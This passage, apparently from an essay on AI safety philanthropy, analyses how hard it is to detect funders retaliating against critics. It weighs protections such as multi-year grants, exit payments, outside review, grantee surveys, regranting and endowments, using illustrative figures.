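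The closest wording to a promise not to retaliate is in the UK government's *Civil Society Covenant* (2025), in which ministers undertook not to treat organizations "any less favourably" for disagreeing with them, whether by denying them funding or excluding them from policy talks. Unlike the foundations' policies, the covenant covers ordinary disagreement about policy. It applies to departments, local authorities and other public bodies, and a joint council of government and charities oversees it. But it doesn't name anyone to judge individual complaints, and it provides no remedy for a charity that loses funding.

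Charities had asked for more. *Civil society sets out priorities for new Covenant*, from NCVO, the main membership body for English charities, recommended oversight by a parliamentary committee, annual reviews and a way to report problems. The government did agree to report every year. The charity network Bond described a slow start in *UK civic space* (2026). By August, Fadi Itani, who helped to draft the covenant and runs the Muslim Charities Forum, was more positive. He wrote in *Government must consult across civil society to deliver the change promised* (2026) that ministers were consulting charities more, though still too few of them. He had more to report about access to ministers than about fairness in funding, which isn't surprising because access is much easier to observe.

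### Why breaches are hard to see

Most applications fail whether or not the applicant has criticized anyone, and funders seldom give full reasons. Suppose that 20 percent of ordinary applications succeed and that retaliation halves the rate for critics to 10 percent. A critic's application then fails 90 percent of the time with retaliation and 80 percent without it, so one rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, in favor of retaliation. A critic who put the chance of retaliation at 30 percent before applying should raise that estimate to about 33 percent after one rejection.

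Many rejections together would be more informative. An outsider comparing critics with other applicants would need about 200 applications from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists and only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the 226 AI safety grants that Manifund counted at Coefficient in 2025 were a fifth of all applications, and one applicant in 20 was a known critic, collecting 200 applications from critics would take about three and a half years. The staff and strategy might have changed by then.

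Retaliation is easier to detect where success is normal. The table assumes in each case that retaliation halves the critic's chance.

| Decision | Ordinary success rate | Likelihood ratio of one refusal | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New application | 20% | 1.125 | About 200 |
| Renewal at a funder that renews most grants | 80% | 3 | About 23 |
| Final approval after staff have recommended the grant | 99% | About 50 | About 11 |

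The last row is close to the rate at Coefficient Giving, which reports that over 99 percent of the grants it has recommended were ultimately approved. If a critic's grant fell through after being recommended, and there was no legal problem, she would have good reason to be suspicious. An intolerant funder would therefore do better to act earlier, when a program officer can decide not to investigate her proposal.

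Because of the same noise, an honest funder can't show that it didn't retaliate. Suppose it receives 30 applications from critics and treats them like everyone else's. It should fund about six, but there is a 12 percent chance that it will fund three or fewer, which would look as if it had halved their chances. Even with thousands of applications, critics might differ from other applicants in the quality of their work, and the funder and its critics would disagree about how to adjust for that.

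### Why AI company employees can enforce more

Employees of AI companies face some of the same pressure as grantees, but many of the promises and threats they receive are in a contract. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to agree never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Within days OpenAI said that it would not take anyone's vested equity, and wrote to former employees to release them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. Former staff could check the release against the agreement they had signed, and could rely on it in court if OpenAI later tried to enforce the terms.

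A grantee who has signed nothing that forbids criticism may still keep quiet because she hopes for a grant that nobody has promised her. The funder can't free her to speak by waiving a contract clause, because no such clause exists.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI systems from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It protects only staff responsible for managing serious safety risks. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway, for legitimate reasons.

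This rule addresses the problem in the detection example, because a court doesn't need 200 dismissals to reach a decision. It can order the company to hand over internal messages about one employee, and if those messages don't settle the matter after she has made her case, the company loses. But the rule doesn't protect an employee who publishes an essay arguing that her company's strategy is foolish, and it doesn't cover grantees, because they aren't the funder's employees.

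Laws for charities have similar limits. The Parliament of Australia's *Not-for-profit Sector Freedom to Advocate Act 2013*, which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as still in force, voids any term in a federal funding agreement that stops a charity from commenting on government policy, except terms that protect confidential or personal information. A judge can strike out a gagging clause because it is written down, but the act doesn't oblige a minister to sign another agreement with the charity. In Britain, the law firm Stone King (2025) thought charities might be able to use the covenant to challenge gagging clauses.

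A private funder could adopt the rule about evidence. Its grant agreements could promise that if it refuses to renew a grant within a year of the grantee publicly criticizing it, an arbitrator will see the file and the funder will have to show that it had other reasons. This would help only existing grantees, and some would hesitate to take their main funder to arbitration in a field where perhaps 60 people make the grants. But the arbitrator could see the funder's notes from before the criticism, which no outsider can see now.

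### Grants that are harder to take away

Other arrangements protect a critic without anyone having to prove a motive. The table shows how much four of them might help the grantee with $300,000 at stake, again under illustrative assumptions.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | As in the earlier examples | $45,000 |
| Three years' money up front | The risk of retaliation halves before she needs a renewal | $22,500 |
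| Automatic exit payment | $150,000 to anyone the funder drops | $22,500 |
| Outside review | The reviewer reverses 40 percent of retaliatory refusals | $27,000 |
| Three other funders | Each has a 20 percent chance of replacing the money | $23,000 |
| All four | Their effects are independent | $3,500 |

A funder that pays a grantee three years in advance can't cut her funding during that time if she criticizes it. By the time she needs a renewal, the program officer may have left or calmed down, and she may have found other support. But the funder also can't stop funding projects that go wrong. If it pays $300,000 a year and a fifth of its grants go wrong after the first year, it wastes an average of $120,000 per grant. A three-year renewal is also worth more than a one-year renewal, so the critic loses more if the officer still holds a grudge.

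Coefficient's largest recent example is a grant to Resolution, a new organization that wants to use AI systems to speed up alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a "$108M base" and another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The announcement attaches no conditions to the base. If the base is in fact unconditional, a quarrel with Coefficient during the grant could endanger at most about a third of the money.

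The announcement doesn't say when or over how many years Coefficient will pay the $108 million, though, and a funder that pays in installments has more chances to find a problem than one that pays everything at the start. If someone at Coefficient decides whether Resolution has hired successfully, the conditional part of the grant also depends partly on staying on good terms with Coefficient. Resolution will have no other funder at first and expects to need more money later, so its leaders still have a reason to be polite. The grant is better evidence that Coefficient will commit large sums than that it has given up its influence.

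Under Coefficient Giving's rules, a grantee with a restricted grant must return any money she hasn't spent or committed by the end date, unless she gets an extension. She sends the extension request to the person who investigated her grant. General support grants are exempt from this rule, so they protect her better against retaliation.

Notice and exit payments give a dropped critic time to find another funder. Inside Philanthropy's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* reports that when Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, restructured in 2021, it expected to spend $400 million on "tie-off" grants that provided up to 18 months of support. Even so, the head of one group that had been getting about $350,000 a year said the money would be hard to replace.

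Open Philanthropy has made similar payments. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research* reproduces a page on a $150,000 exit grant to a group that wanted to improve how science works. The grant equaled one year of funding at the rate of the group's previous grant. Open Philanthropy explained that it had given science policy less attention than planned and couldn't properly evaluate the group's work.

A payment like this protects critics only if everyone gets it. If staff decide case by case, they can be generous to the grantees they like and give a critic only 30 days' notice. An automatic payment avoids this, but a funder that drops 40 percent of its grantees would spend an average of $60,000 per grant on exit payments, partly for work it no longer believes in.

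### Making refusals easier to check

A critic who gets written reasons for a refusal can at least check whether they make sense. The reasons are more useful if the funder wrote down its standards before she criticized it. Levine's 2018 guidance came close to this by asking program officers to try to make sure that grantees knew the criteria for renewal and their real chances of getting it. Suppose a grantee has an email from March saying that renewal depends on two finished papers. She finishes them, publishes an attack on the funder in May and gets a refusal in June that mentions neither paper. The email and the refusal together would be much stronger evidence of retaliation than a rejection without reasons.

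Giving reasons takes staff time, however, and a careful program officer may write something bland to avoid an argument. He may also sincerely find a critic's reasoning weak because he rejects its conclusion, as in Prendergast's model, and then even his honest explanation won't help her.

Publishing a list of excluded topics, which Good Ventures never did, would remove one source of suspicion more easily. A commenter on the quick take by Muehlhauser, who posts on the EA Forum as lukeprog, thought it generally unfair to criticize donors for declining work that conflicts with their values, but wanted such an important funder to be fairly open about which niches it has ruled out.

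Outside review goes further because someone else looks at the decision. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* already provides for some of this. Staff who investigate grants must disclose family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and other ties that could bias them. Coefficient's lawyers can then require an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Most of the listed ties would make someone too generous. Coefficient could add "has publicly criticized me or my program" to the disclosure form, and a critic's renewal would then go to a colleague the critic hadn't targeted.

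A colleague who reviews a rejection may share the program officer's resentment, so an outside reviewer would be better, if the funder can find one who understands the work and isn't hoping for a grant. Also, if only critics have their rejections reviewed, a weak applicant can improve her chances by publishing a complaint just before the deadline. The funder could prevent this by also sending the reviewer a random sample of other rejections, though it would then have to pay for more reviews.

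Published statistics on how critics fare would be easy to produce, but the sample sizes discussed above would limit what they could show. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a critic. If a funder kept a list of critics, even for honest reasons, a later employee could use it as a blacklist, so an outside researcher should hold it.

Anonymous surveys measure the chilling effect more directly than grant statistics do. Many foundations hire the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit, to survey their grantees and compare the answers across foundations. The center's *Funder-Grantee Relationships* lists among its measures how fairly grantees feel the funder treats them and how comfortable they are approaching it with a problem. The Gates Foundation promises in *Our commitment to grantees* to have outside parties collect confidential feedback. Open Philanthropy ran its own survey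 in 2018, according to Levine, so grantees had to trust the funder itself to keep their answers anonymous.

A foundation's ratings should be compared with those of other foundations because grantees tend to rate their funders generously. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (2020) warned that grantees overwhelmingly use the positive side of its seven-point scale, so a funder with a score of 5.5 may look good and still be rated lower than most. Publishing the results also makes them more credible. The Trump Foundation, an Israeli education funder with no connection to the US president, put the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Memo of Key Findings and Recommendations* (2022) on its website, even though its grantees rated its impact on their field lower than other funders' grantees rated theirs, and the rating had fallen since 2020.

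An AI safety funder could add a survey question asking whether grantees had held back criticism in the past year because they feared for their funding. The UK government's *Illustration document* treats reports of such self-censorship as a warning sign that the covenant isn't working. But a survey can't show whether the fear is justified. It may also miss the people with the most to report, because critics who lost their grants are probably no longer on the mailing list. In a small program, a detailed answer can identify its writer even without a name.

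### Giving someone else the decision

A donor can also let other people choose the grants, which protects critics from their program officers and possibly from the donor. How much it protects them depends on the details of the process, as SFF's shows. Oliver Habryka, who helped build that process, described it in a conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund. Several recommenders each list the organizations they would fund, in the order they would fund them. The donor decides how much to trust each recommender, and software simulates which grants would result from giving another million dollars. The donor then chooses how much to give.

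Having several recommenders helps a critic because one person's grudge can't keep her out if another likes her work. But the donor decides last. Habryka thinks this attracts donors, since they can see where their money would go before committing it. But if a donor sees a critic he dislikes near the top, he can also shift his money to a recommender who left her out, or give less, without mentioning her.

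The organizers can restrict speech as well. In the same conversation, Habryka said SFF had adopted a lifetime ban for anyone whose statements remotely resembled advocating violence, even in a fictional character's joke, and he thought the rule had a chilling effect. He also said SFF had stopped all advance payments to advocacy groups mid-round, which delayed between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 organizations that had been relying on the money. Habryka was planning a rival process, so he had a reason to stress SFF's faults. But if his account is right, an applicant with a friendly donor and friendly recommenders can still lose out because of the people who run the software.

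Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding other groups' research and shared infrastructure, so some researchers can get money without applying to Coefficient. But Resolution's staff may still avoid passing Coefficient's money to its harshest critics while hoping for a larger grant themselves.

An endowment removes the donor from funding decisions more completely. He gives one large sum, without conditions, to a legally independent organization, and can't take it back if its trustees fund someone who attacks him. During the argument over Good Ventures' exit in 2024, a commenter proposed this and suggested that Moskovitz could then tell critics he didn't control the grants. Moskovitz replied that the public would still hold him responsible for whatever the money paid for, which was the argument that had talked him out of the idea. He said a public statement correcting the story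 about the San Francisco district attorney had helped only a little.

Habryka agreed that Moskovitz would still get the blame but wanted the endowment anyway, because it would have made the field's funding more diverse. Moskovitz's argument explains why an endowment is unattractive to a donor, who keeps the responsibility and loses control, but it doesn't show that the endowment would fail to protect grantees. That drawback would also make an endowment an unusually convincing signal of tolerance, because a donor who hated criticism would be even more reluctant than other donors to fund critics he couldn't stop. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if the field couldn't find enough other donors.

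Endowments are expensive, though. At a payout of 5 percent a year, $1 billion supports $50 million in annual grants. Donors who expect very powerful AI within a few years won't want to leave the other $950 million unspent, so they might prefer a fund that spends $200 million a year for five years. The trustees could also be as touchy as any donor, and nobody could replace their money if they were. If a donor picks only old friends as trustees, they may protect him without being asked.

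Having several funders is the simplest protection, and it also helps a grantee whose funder drops her for ordinary reasons. But each new funder has to hire staff, and each grantee has to write more applications. The protection depends on the funders deciding independently. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that the money it directs from donors other than Good Ventures had more than doubled since 2024, which makes it less dependent on Moskovitz. This doesn't protect a grantee from retaliation by her program officer if the other donors also take his advice.

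Funders that share no staff or money can still copy one another's decisions. Linch (2023), a volunteer and occasional contractor for the LTFF, warned in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that when a fairly well-known project has no funding from other grantmakers, there is sometimes a reason. This is sensible advice because the others may know about misconduct or failed work that they can't discuss in public. But a grantmaker who follows it may turn down a critic because her last funder did, and if that funder was retaliating, the grantmaker unknowingly adds to the punishment. In the table, three other funders cut her expected loss to $23,000. If each became only 10 percent likely to replace the money after hearing of the refusal, her expected loss would be about $32,800. The first funder could prevent some of this by giving her a letter explaining the refusal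 to show the others.
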